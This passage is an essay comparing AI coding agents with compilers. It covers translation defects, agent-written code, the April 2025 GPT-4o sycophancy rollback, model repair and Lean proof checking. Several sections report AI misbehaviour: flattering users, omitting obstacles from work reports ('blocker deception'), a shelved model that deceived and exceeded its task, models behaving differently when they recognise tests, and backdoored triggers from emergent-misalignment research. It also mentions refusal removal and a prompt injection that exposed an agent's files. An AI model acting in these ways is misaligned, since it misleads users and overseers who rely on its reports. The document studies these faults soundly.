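Haldar answered the determinism objection by saying that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts. This approach works well when a test can recognise a wrong result, so it might seem to answer the specification argument too. Suppose an agent gets a task wrong one time in ten, and the tests catch nine wrong programs in ten and never reject a right one. If the agent makes a fresh attempt whenever a test fails, only about one in 91 of the programs that pass will be wrong.

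Most of the examples in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* are of this kind. A cache may return a value quickly or slowly, but the value has to be the same. A garbage collector, which reclaims memory that a program has finished with, runs at unpredictable moments but must never reclaim memory the program can still reach. In both cases engineers know exactly what may vary and what may not. But updates to software libraries, another of Haldar's examples, can change a program's results, so programmers often stay with one version.

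Having several agents write the same program can't make up for a missing specification. If three agents each wrote a program for the shop owner and then voted, the vote would show the most common reading of the request, which might not be the owner's. Mutation testing, which checks whether tests catch small changes to a program, wouldn't help either. If an agent wrote program A and a thorough set of tests to match, those tests would fail after any change to A, including the change that turned it into the program the owner wanted.

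Haldar's reply conflicts less with the specification argument than it seems to, because his list of remedies begins with "clear, detailed specifications". A reliable system can contain parts that often fail, but somebody has to specify what the whole system should do.

### Models doing a compiler's job

If missing specifications were the only cause of a model's mistakes, it would make none when its input is a program and the correct result is defined. Researchers have tested this by giving models tasks that compilers normally do.

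In *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 to translate 20 C routines, such as matrix multiplication and image rotation, into assembly language. They ran the results and checked them with GCC and Clang. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced correct assembly in 28 percent of attempts for x86 processors and 35 percent for ARM processors, which have simpler instructions. Most errors were obvious. Of roughly 18,400 recorded across the models, 88 percent prevented the program from building, and only 3 percent were wrong results from a program that ran.

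*Guaranteed Guess* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly translated x86 assembly into instructions for RISC-V, another family of processors, in 7.55 percent of cases, while a model trained for the task did so in 89.63 percent. When the researchers translated to ARM instead, accuracy fell to between 45 and 50 percent on code that a compiler had optimised. In *QiMeng-NeuComBack* (2025), the best general-purpose model turned a compiler's intermediate code into working assembly in 45.7 percent of cases.

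These were plain errors, by models since overtaken by newer ones. In *Beyond Source Code*, Tadesse, d'Amorim and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model, GPT-5.2, and directly compared plain error with missing specification. They asked it to write equivalents of 300 short C programs, written for an online programming site, in Rust, a newer language designed to prevent memory errors. The model was sometimes given the C code and sometimes only a description of what the program did, which GPT-5.2 had written from the code. It had three attempts at each program and, after each failure, received a report of what had gone wrong.

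| What the model saw | Passed on first attempt | Passed within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| C code (two runs) | 275 and 282 | 291 and 296 |
| Description only | 216 | 259 |
| Corrected description only | 274 | 286 |

To correct the descriptions, the researchers had the model rebuild each C program from its description alone. If the rebuilt program failed the tests, the model revised the description.

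One of the 300 programs illustrates Keles's argument. It finds cube roots by Newton's method, which starts from a guess and improves it until the error is small enough. The first description left out the starting guess. The C code starts from half the number, but the model's Rust version started from 1 and so stopped at a slightly different approximation. The description asked only for an approximation within the permitted error, and nothing in it favored either starting guess.

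The model failed on 1 to 3 percent of the programs when it had the code, and on 14 percent when it had only the first description. Most of the failures in the second case therefore came from information that the description left out. The result for corrected descriptions is slightly overstated, because the researchers used the same tests to correct the descriptions and to score the Rust code.

Even a failure rate of 1 percent would be intolerable in a compiler. The newest version of LLVM in the Csmith tests miscompiled about two programs in a million.

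The true rate for models may be higher than such tests suggest. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) examined eleven systems that use language models to translate C into Rust and have published their results. Hassnain ran each original program and its translation on newly generated inputs and, as with Csmith, counted a difference only where the C program's behaviour was well defined. All eleven systems had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 separate defects in 126 translations, and 93 of the defects caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs.

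One C function in the collection returns the nth hexagonal number, n(2n − 1). Its Rust translation adds up the first n odd numbers, which gives n². The two agree when n is 0 or 1, but for n = 3 the C function returns 15 and the Rust function returns 9. Another translation, of the standard tool `tail`, printed the last three lines of a file when the user asked for the last three bytes. Neither mistake can be attributed to a gap in the specification.

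The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. For 81 of these, the released check never compared the two programs on an input that would have exposed the fault. The system that mistranslated the hexagonal function used the verification tool Kani, but the set-up never reached the line that compared the two results. In another system, a test printed a failure message but then returned the success code, and the checking program looked only at that code.

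These cases matter to anyone who, like Martin, relies on tests instead of reading. Hassnain also tested the new checks by planting bugs in translations that had seemed correct. The checks caught between 20 and 91 percent of these bugs, depending on the system, so more real defects probably remain. *SpeC2Rust* (2026) reports translating eight whole C projects into Rust that passes all the original end-to-end tests, but passing those tests doesn't show that the Rust code behaves identically to the C code.

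### A C compiler that no person wrote

A model can also write a compiler instead of acting as one. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes doing this at Anthropic in early 2026. He had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on a shared project without internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote a C compiler in 100,000 lines of Rust, at a usage cost of just under $20,000.

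Carlini didn't supervise the agents as they wrote the code. Each agent worked in a loop, claiming a task by creating a file that marked it as taken. He put most of his effort into the tests, because he found that if they weren't nearly perfect, Claude would "solve the wrong problem".

This approach stalled when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini's solution was to treat GCC's output as correct. A program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, Claude's compiler had made a mistake in at least one of its files, and the agents could narrow down where by moving files between the two compilers. Different agents could then work on different bugs.

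The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three families of processors, and it passed 99 percent of most compiler test suites, including one of GCC's own. It also had known defects:

- It couldn't produce compact enough code for the first stage of starting Linux on x86, so it handed that part to GCC.
- Its assembler and its linker, which joins pieces of machine code into a complete program, were still buggy.
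- Even with all its optimisations on, its programs ran less efficiently than GCC's did with optimisation off.
- It failed to build some projects, and late in the work, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked before.

Carlini was excited by the result but also uneasy. He used to break into companies' products to test their security, and he writes that the thought of programmers deploying software they have never verified is "a real concern".

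The compiler Claude wrote is an ordinary program with no language model inside it. It can be as repeatable as GCC, and anyone can read its source code to see what each part is supposed to do, which nobody can do with Claude's weights. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM and Clang, read the code within weeks and reviewed it in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He was generally impressed, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

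The compiler the agents wrote is therefore opaque in the way other compilers are, not in the way the model is. When the agents finished, no person or group understood the program as GCC's developers collectively understand GCC, but people could gain that understanding by reading the code. They can judge whether a routine is correct without knowing why Claude's weights led it to write that routine, just as they can review a colleague's code without studying the colleague's brain.

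One remaining difference is that part of what people know about GCC is in its developers' memories, while no one, including the agents, remembers writing Claude's compiler. Each agent started its session with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes and progress files. Anything they passed on to one another had to be in the files, which could make the written record more complete than a human team's. That record could also be wrong, since the agents wrote the notes as well as the code.

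Leaving the code unread was easier to justify in this project than it is for most software. The C language has a standard, other people had spent decades writing tests for C compilers, and the agents could use GCC to get the right answer whenever they needed one. A shop's customer database has no comparable standard, existing tests or reference program.

### How often agents' code goes wrong

Researchers have begun to measure how well agents' code works in real projects. They mostly study pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked at changes that popular open-source projects had accepted in the first half of 2025. Within 30 days, 3.7 percent of the agents' changes needed a fix, compared with 2.3 percent of people's. Among changes to the same project, the odds of a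 fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. A language model identified the fixes, and a human checker agreed with 90 percent of them. The researchers also cite a finding that 61.4 percent of agents' pull requests had no recorded review by a person, so unread code was already common.

Agents did better than people in two other studies. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), projects reversed changes by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 32 percent less often than changes by people. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) looked for changes that might stop other software from working with a program, and found them in 3.45 percent of agents' patches and 7.40 percent of people's.

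The disagreement is partly about what to count. Counts of fixes and reversals miss faults that nobody notices, and faults are less likely to be noticed in code that nobody reads. People may also give agents smaller or easier jobs. On this evidence, mostly about agents from 2025, their rate of ordinary defects was roughly the same as people's. That falls short of Seemann's standard, which is to do better than human programmers, and far short of a mature compiler's record.

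The results for security are much worse. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. In each task, an agent had to rewrite code in which people had once left a security hole. The instructions described what the code should do but didn't mention security. Six leading agents produced working code in 74 to 91 percent of the tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and passed the security tests in only 25.1 percent. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes one of the other five models. The researchers chose code where people had already made security mistakes, so the result doesn't mean that three-quarters of all code written by agents is insecure.

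Some of these failures seem to be plain errors, and others gaps in the specification. Someone who asks for a program to unpack archives hasn't said that a maliciously crafted archive mustn't overwrite files elsewhere on the disk, but both the user and a competent programmer would take that for granted. Other security rules are harder to guess, such as which employees may see which records. Wu and colleagues found that agents almost never secured code that depended on an unstated policy.

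Better instructions help only partly. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports that asking for production-ready code cut the rate of flaws caused by unstated security rules from 24.2 to 6.1 percent, but the rate of flaws caused by following an insecure instruction rose from 8.3 to 25.0 percent. In 90 of the 434 runs that produced a vulnerability, the agent delivered the insecure code even though it had explicitly acknowledged the risk.

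Agents also copy flaws from the code around them. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write the missing code. The task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the vulnerability in 91 percent of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42 percent when it was insecure. The gap averaged 35 percentage points across five models. Warning the agents not to copy bugs narrowed the gap but didn't eliminate it.

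A compiler bug can also affect many programs, but fixing the compiler and recompiling the programs will correct them all. When an agent copies a flaw into new source code, somebody has to find and correct each copy. Other agents can do some of that work, as they do in Martin's loop. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review vulnerable code the agents had just written, they identified the flaw in 70 percent of cases. In the other 30 percent, if nobody had read the code, the flaw would have shipped unless another check had caught it.

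## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025 and how faults are repaired

Somebody who finds a flaw in code that an agent wrote can correct the code, but it is much harder to correct the model so that it stops making the same mistake. Eline, writing in February 2026, thinks the comparison with compilers fails at this point.

### From a bug report to its cause

Eline argues that compiler developers can find and repair a reported bug because people wrote the compiler as ordinary code. The developers also add a regression test, a small program that fails if anyone reintroduces the bug, so users can be fairly confident that it won't come back. According to Eline, nobody can find the weights responsible for a language model's mistake, and even someone who found them couldn't adjust them to correct it.

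Sebastian Hans (2026), in *Understanding how software works*, makes a similar argument from the user's side. He admits he doesn't understand all the layers of software and hardware beneath his own programs, but each layer has a specification, and in principle he could work down through them. If he suspected a fault in the Java compiler, he could study its code, ask one of its developers or pay someone to look. He has none of these options with a language model, because even the people who built it don't understand it. His example is prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model text that makes it do something its operator didn't want. Years after people identified the problem, somebody got Muse, Meta's AI agent, to reveal all the files on its system.

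An engineer can retrace every calculation in a repeatable model and may find each one correct even though the answer is wrong. So determinism can't fully explain why Hans can go down through the layers that transform his code, though he thinks it does. In a compiler, the search for a fault ends at a line of code that somebody can compare with what it was meant to do.

### A GCC bug from July 2014

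For example, in July 2014, people testing a new version of the Linux kernel reported unpredictable crashes in the function that shares out work among processors. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, examined the machine code and found that the compiler, GCC 4.9, had put two instructions in the wrong order.

A function keeps temporary values in a region of memory called the stack, and must reserve space there before storing a value. The code GCC generated saved a value first and reserved the space afterwards. This was usually harmless, but if a hardware signal interrupted the processor between the two instructions, the code that handled the signal could overwrite the value.

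Torvalds reported the bug to GCC's developers, who already had a report of it, number 61801. Richard Biener had fixed it on 17 July. The fault was in a function called `sched_analyze_2`, in the part of GCC that reorders instructions to make programs faster. GCC keeps notes for debugging tools among the instructions, and these should have no effect on the machine code. When a note mentioned a piece of handwritten assembly, the function treated the note like the assembly itself, and so recorded wrongly which instructions had to stay in order. Biener's patch changed a few lines to prevent this, and he added a test to GCC's collection.

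On 26 July Torvalds changed the kernel's build settings to turn off the notes, which protected people who still had the faulty compiler. GCC 4.9.2, released that October, included Biener's patch.

The patch gives users more assurance than the test does. The test checks one short program, but anyone who reads the patch can see why it should work for every program with a note that mentions assembly.

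### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI had to repair a very different kind of fault. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

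The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI had tested many of them separately before merging them into one model. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals to rate the model's answers, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings score them 5 and 9. Training on the main signal alone favours the honest answer, but if both signals count equally, it favours the flattering one, which averages 7.5 against 6.5. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first account, gave the simpler explanation that the company had paid too much attention to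 short-term feedback.

Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured it. OpenAI relied on the test results over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

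OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

Neither account explains why OpenAI restored the whole earlier model instead of repairing the new one, but it was probably because the earlier model was ready and millions of people had already used it. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself and that several may have contributed to the problem in combination. To find out which, it would have had to train and test further versions with different changes left out.

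Compiler developers also withdraw bad changes, but they store each change separately, so they can often remove one and keep the rest. When OpenAI went back to its earlier model, it removed the update's improvements along with the flattery.

Willison (2025) found the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of an outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". The second account describes something like a regression test, since OpenAI was adding measurements of sycophancy to its pre-launch checks. OpenAI also promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when it couldn't measure them perfectly, to give more weight to its testers' impressions, and to try some models on volunteers first. It conceded that its tests would never catch everything.

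Developers can run regression tests on a model by keeping a set of questions that once drew flattering answers and putting them to every new version, so Eline goes too far in treating such tests as impossible. But developers have no readable change, like Biener's patch, that would give them a reason to expect good answers to questions outside the set.

### Why changing one thing changes others

Even a toy network with two weights is hard to repair in one place. Suppose it outputs the first weight for request A, the second for C, and their sum for B. Its answers to B and C are right, but its answer to A should be 1.

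| | Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 and 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| After correcting A | 1 and 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| After also correcting B | 1 and 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

No pair of weights gives all three right answers. In an ordinary program, a programmer could add a line that deals only with A. A large network has many more weights, so it has more room for a narrow repair, but it also has to handle far more requests than anybody could list.

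Developers usually change a model's behaviour with more training, which can also affect behaviour unrelated to that training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the reply contained a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model eight questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what someone who was bored might try. It gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 percent of the time, including some recommending that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no hostile or harmful answers to the same questions.

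The insecure code alone was not enough to cause this. In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the same replies no longer had the broad effect. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. This model seemed normal until the researchers included the marker, so someone testing the model without it would have found nothing wrong.

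Later work supports the idea that narrow and broad behaviour share the same machinery. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule and found no convincing case of a model learning the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere. They also measured how training changed the model's internal activity. The changes on the training examples overlapped moderately or highly with those on unrelated test questions, much as requests A and B share a weight in the toy example.

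They also found that activity inside the model before any narrow training helped predict which questions would later get worse answers. If that holds up, developers might be able to foresee some of the side effects of a repair.

### Repairs that have worked

Researchers have also changed models without retraining them. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model stores a fact. They scrambled the subject's name so that the model got the fact wrong, then restored the model's internal values one location at a time to see which of them brought back the right answer. Next they altered the weights of one layer to install a new fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Rome. They calculated the change to disturb the layer's response to other typical inputs as little as possible. The edited model placed the tower in Rome in sentences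 quite unlike the one used to make the edit.

Locating a fact in a model and editing it are less closely connected than they seem, though together they resemble finding a fault and patching it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that locating a fact gave almost no indication of which layer was best to edit. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues found that edited models often failed to update other facts that depended on the edited one. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Wanli Yang, Fei Sun and colleagues (2024) reported that a single edit could sometimes ruin a model's general performance.

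Broad behaviour can be easy to remove. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open models that had learned to refuse harmful requests. When they erased one pattern of internal activity in each model, the model mostly stopped refusing, with little effect on its other abilities. This edit made the models less safe, but the same approach can repair a model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found a feature that was more active in models with the fault that Betley and colleagues had discovered. Suppressing it made harmful answers less common. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored good behaviour, so narrow training can repair a model's broader behaviour as well as damage it.

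These results contradict Eline's claim that nobody could usefully adjust the weights, but they support the weaker claim that nobody can yet predict what else an adjustment will change.

Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and add safeguards around the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters at Anthropic that check a model's inputs and outputs. In the company's tests, the filters reduced the success rate of attempts to get forbidden information from 86 to 4.4 percent, and the model refused only slightly more ordinary requests. Engineers can replace a filter without changing the model, but the filters are also neural networks, so repairing them raises the same problems.

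Repairing a fault by adding instructions takes even less work. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to report on its work without mentioning an obstacle, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The instructions didn't change the model's weights, so a customer who runs the model in another program without those instructions shouldn't expect the improvement.

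### Old programs break too

People who maintain large programs will recognise much of this. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system, estimated in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that repairing a defect had a 20 to 50 percent chance of introducing another. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled repairs to four large operating systems and found that at least 15 to 24 percent were faulty and had affected users.

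A program's parts can also depend on one another in ways nobody intended. Torvalds wrote that the mistake behind the 2014 crashes apparently dated from GCC 4.5, released in 2010, and was noticed because GCC 4.9 optimised programs slightly differently. So for four years, other parts of the compiler had kept a serious bug mostly harmless by accident.

A program written by people therefore can't always be repaired in one place. Its advantage is that when a repair causes a second fault, developers can look for it in the same way as the first. This usually works, but Carlini found that fixes to Claude's C compiler kept breaking things that had worked.

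### A model that OpenAI didn't release

By 2026 OpenAI had put its promise about blocking launches into practice. It says in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that it had introduced an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend and could stop the model from being used even inside the company.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It also did worse than the previous model on two tests, which measured how well it kept to its authorised task and reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than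 Predecessor'*).

This was a better outcome than in April 2025, because OpenAI found the fault and acted on it before the launch. But OpenAI again rejected a whole model because of the fault, even though the model was presumably better than its predecessor at many things. A compiler team with one bad optimisation would normally switch it off and release the rest.

The next Astra model that OpenAI did release had new weaknesses. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the system card, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, they left out obstacles more often and were at first easier to persuade to answer high-risk requests, so OpenAI adjusted them to refuse more.

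On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which propose that developers should have to document the safety of a large reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The guidelines also cover investigating incidents in which a model misbehaves. The aim is a safety argument as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI acknowledges that this is hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

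All of these measures depend on tests, and the tests may be getting less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz concludes that a new version may be worse than the last even when their scores are similar, because a model that recognises a test can behave better during it than in ordinary use. GCC's developers don't have this worry about their regression tests, because GCC compiles a test program by the same rules as any other program, unless somebody has tampered with the compiler as Thompson described.

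## Computer proofs and a neural network inside a compiler

A model's behaviour in tests matters less to people who check every output they mean to use. A small program can check a mathematical proof, regardless of who or what wrote it. Mathematicians and philosophers began arguing about using computers in proofs fifty years ago, over a theorem about colouring maps.

### The four-colour theorem

The four colour theorem says that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed, largely by hand, that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of a list of small arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, a computer then showed that a map containing it could be coloured with four colours if every smaller map could. The smallest five-colour map therefore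 couldn't contain any of the arrangements, though it would have to contain at least one, so no such map exists. The list had 1,834 arrangements, and the computer ran for over a month, according to Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*.

Nobody could repeat the computer's part of the proof by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that belief in the theorem therefore depended on an extra premise, that carefully written programs reliably output true claims. People learn from experience that programs are reliable, just as they learn that a thermometer is. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem was not known a priori (independently of experience) and that mathematics had become partly an experimental science.

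Two other philosophers, Detlefsen and Luker, agreed that the knowledge was empirical but replied that mathematics had in some sense always been like that. Tyler Burge rejected Tymoczko's extra premise in 1998 by comparing reliance on a computer with reliance on memory. A mathematician halfway through a long proof may remember proving a lemma that morning. She uses it without first testing her memory, and her paper doesn't list a good memory among its assumptions. In Burge's view she is entitled to rely on her memory unless she has reason to doubt it. Appel and Haken understood what their program did with each arrangement, so it was carrying out their own reasoning, only faster, and they could rely on it in the same way.

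Duede and Davey side with Burge. They concede that Appel and Haken had to test the computer and program before they could regard them as reasoning on their behalf, but say these tests are not part of the justification for the theorem. Tymoczko could fairly answer that this only moves his premise to an earlier stage. The dispute matters less to someone who wants to know whether to rely on the theorem, since both sides think that people know the theorem and that evidence of a malfunction would undermine that knowledge.

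The hand-checked part of the proof wasn't safer than the computer's part. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen who had checked about 40 percent of one long argument in that part, reported a significant error, which Appel and Haken repaired. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, finished a version in which a program called Coq (now Rocq) checked the entire proof. Gonthier started from a later proof that needed only 633 arrangements. He also used Coq to prove that the program that examined the arrangements was correct, so people now have to trust only Coq, not that program.

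### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Coq is a proof assistant, a program in which people write proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians now mostly use another one, Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

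Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The symbol `∧` means "and". The first line states that for any two claims p and q, if h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" is true. The second line is the proof, which takes the two halves of h and puts them together in the opposite order. Lean checks it like this:

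1. Since h proves "p and q", `h.right` proves q and `h.left` proves p.
2. A proof of q followed by a proof of p is a proof of "q and p".
3. The first line promised "q and p", so the proof is valid.

If the second line were `⟨h.left, h.right⟩`, the pair would start with a proof of p instead of q, and Lean would reject it. Long proofs consist of very many steps of about this size.

Lean's kernel checks each step of a proof. Other parts of Lean help people write proofs, for example by searching for a missing step, and language models can now write whole proofs. None of these tools has to be reliable, because the kernel must still check the complete proof, and a correct kernel will reject any proof with a bad step.

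### When the kernel is wrong

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and both Lean and a separately written checker called nanoda accepted it. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the two checkers had different bugs. When Lean's kernel processed certain complicated definitions, one part could disappear before the kernel had checked it, so nonsense there could go undetected. nanoda did check that part, but the version Kumar used had a bug that made it miss the kind of mistake this proof contained. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a report that isolated their bug, and by then a fix for nanoda's bug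 had been available for a week.

Separately written compilers are good checks on one another because they rarely make the same mistake by accident. They provide less assurance if a person or an AI model can search for two different mistakes that fit together. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent proof checkers are worth having. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and the stored proofs they need take up a lot of memory. He prefers an older design in which the programming language prevents anything outside the kernel from creating a theorem.

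Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura had some evidence against it. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI model specialised in security to find more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These were bugs found by deliberate search, not false proofs that anybody had published, but they show that a second checker can catch what the first one misses.

### Knowledge from an opaque source

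Duede and Davey ask whether Burge's argument also applies to neural networks. They imagine a network that has learned to identify maps that need only four colours and has never made a mistake in testing. Mathematicians give it Appel and Haken's 1,834 cases, and it classifies them all as colourable with four colours. (This simplifies what Appel and Haken's program had to show.) The mathematicians would then have strong evidence for the theorem but not a priori knowledge, because nobody knows what procedure the network follows, so nobody can say that it is doing their reasoning for them. Burge describes a similar case, a genius who is always right but whose explanations nobody can follow.

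The situation changes if the model also writes a proof in a formal language. The proof may be far too long for anyone to read, but a proof checker can go through it, and people can understand each step the checker takes. Duede and Davey conclude that mathematicians can then know the theorem a priori despite the model's opacity, because their knowledge comes from the checker.

This is convincing for people who understand the checker, but most mathematicians have never read Lean's kernel. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". By Duede and Davey's standard, that may be true of him but not of Lean's developers, who know how the kernel works. But mathematicians have always relied on theorems whose proofs they haven't read. With Lean,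 they rely on a few programs that specialists have examined instead of on a paper's referees.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that, under the hypothesis, all the function's zeros lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. If true, the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

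Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no written proof. An expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the note seemed insane and that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof on four grounds:

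- The formal statement is a correct statement of the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people had confirmed.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several independent checkers accept the proof.

None of these depends on how reliable Claude is, whether it would write the same proof twice or whether anybody understands the argument. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because Lean users can add any assumption as an axiom, including the theorem they are supposed to prove. nanoda took about 28 minutes to check the whole proof on a large computer, and a newer checker called con-leche took just over three. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it couldn't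 handle one of the definitions. That was inconvenient but harmless, since failing to accept a valid proof doesn't lead anyone to believe something false.

People still have to judge the first of the four grounds, which was fairly easy here. Mathlib's statement is that any complex number at which the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, unless the number is 1 or a negative even number. Mathlib excludes 1 because the zeta function has no natural value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value there. Nobody could have adjusted this statement to suit the proof, since *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal statement in Mathlib well before Alpöge's announcement.

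Other statements are easier to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard that first set out the four tests, gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c if n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

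Lean would never accept a proof of that statement, so people would notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. No natural number is below 0, so Lean will accept a proof of any theorem that begins "for every natural number n below 0", whatever follows. Buzzard gives the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom had recently proved in Lean, as an example of a statement that is hard to judge. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and he had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully.

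A successful check can also verify something other than what readers assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard counted about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. OpenAI had also published a proof about the equations of fluid flow in both English and Lean. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof doesn't follow the English one. The Lean check therefore supports the formal theorem, but it isn't evidence about whether the English argument is sound.

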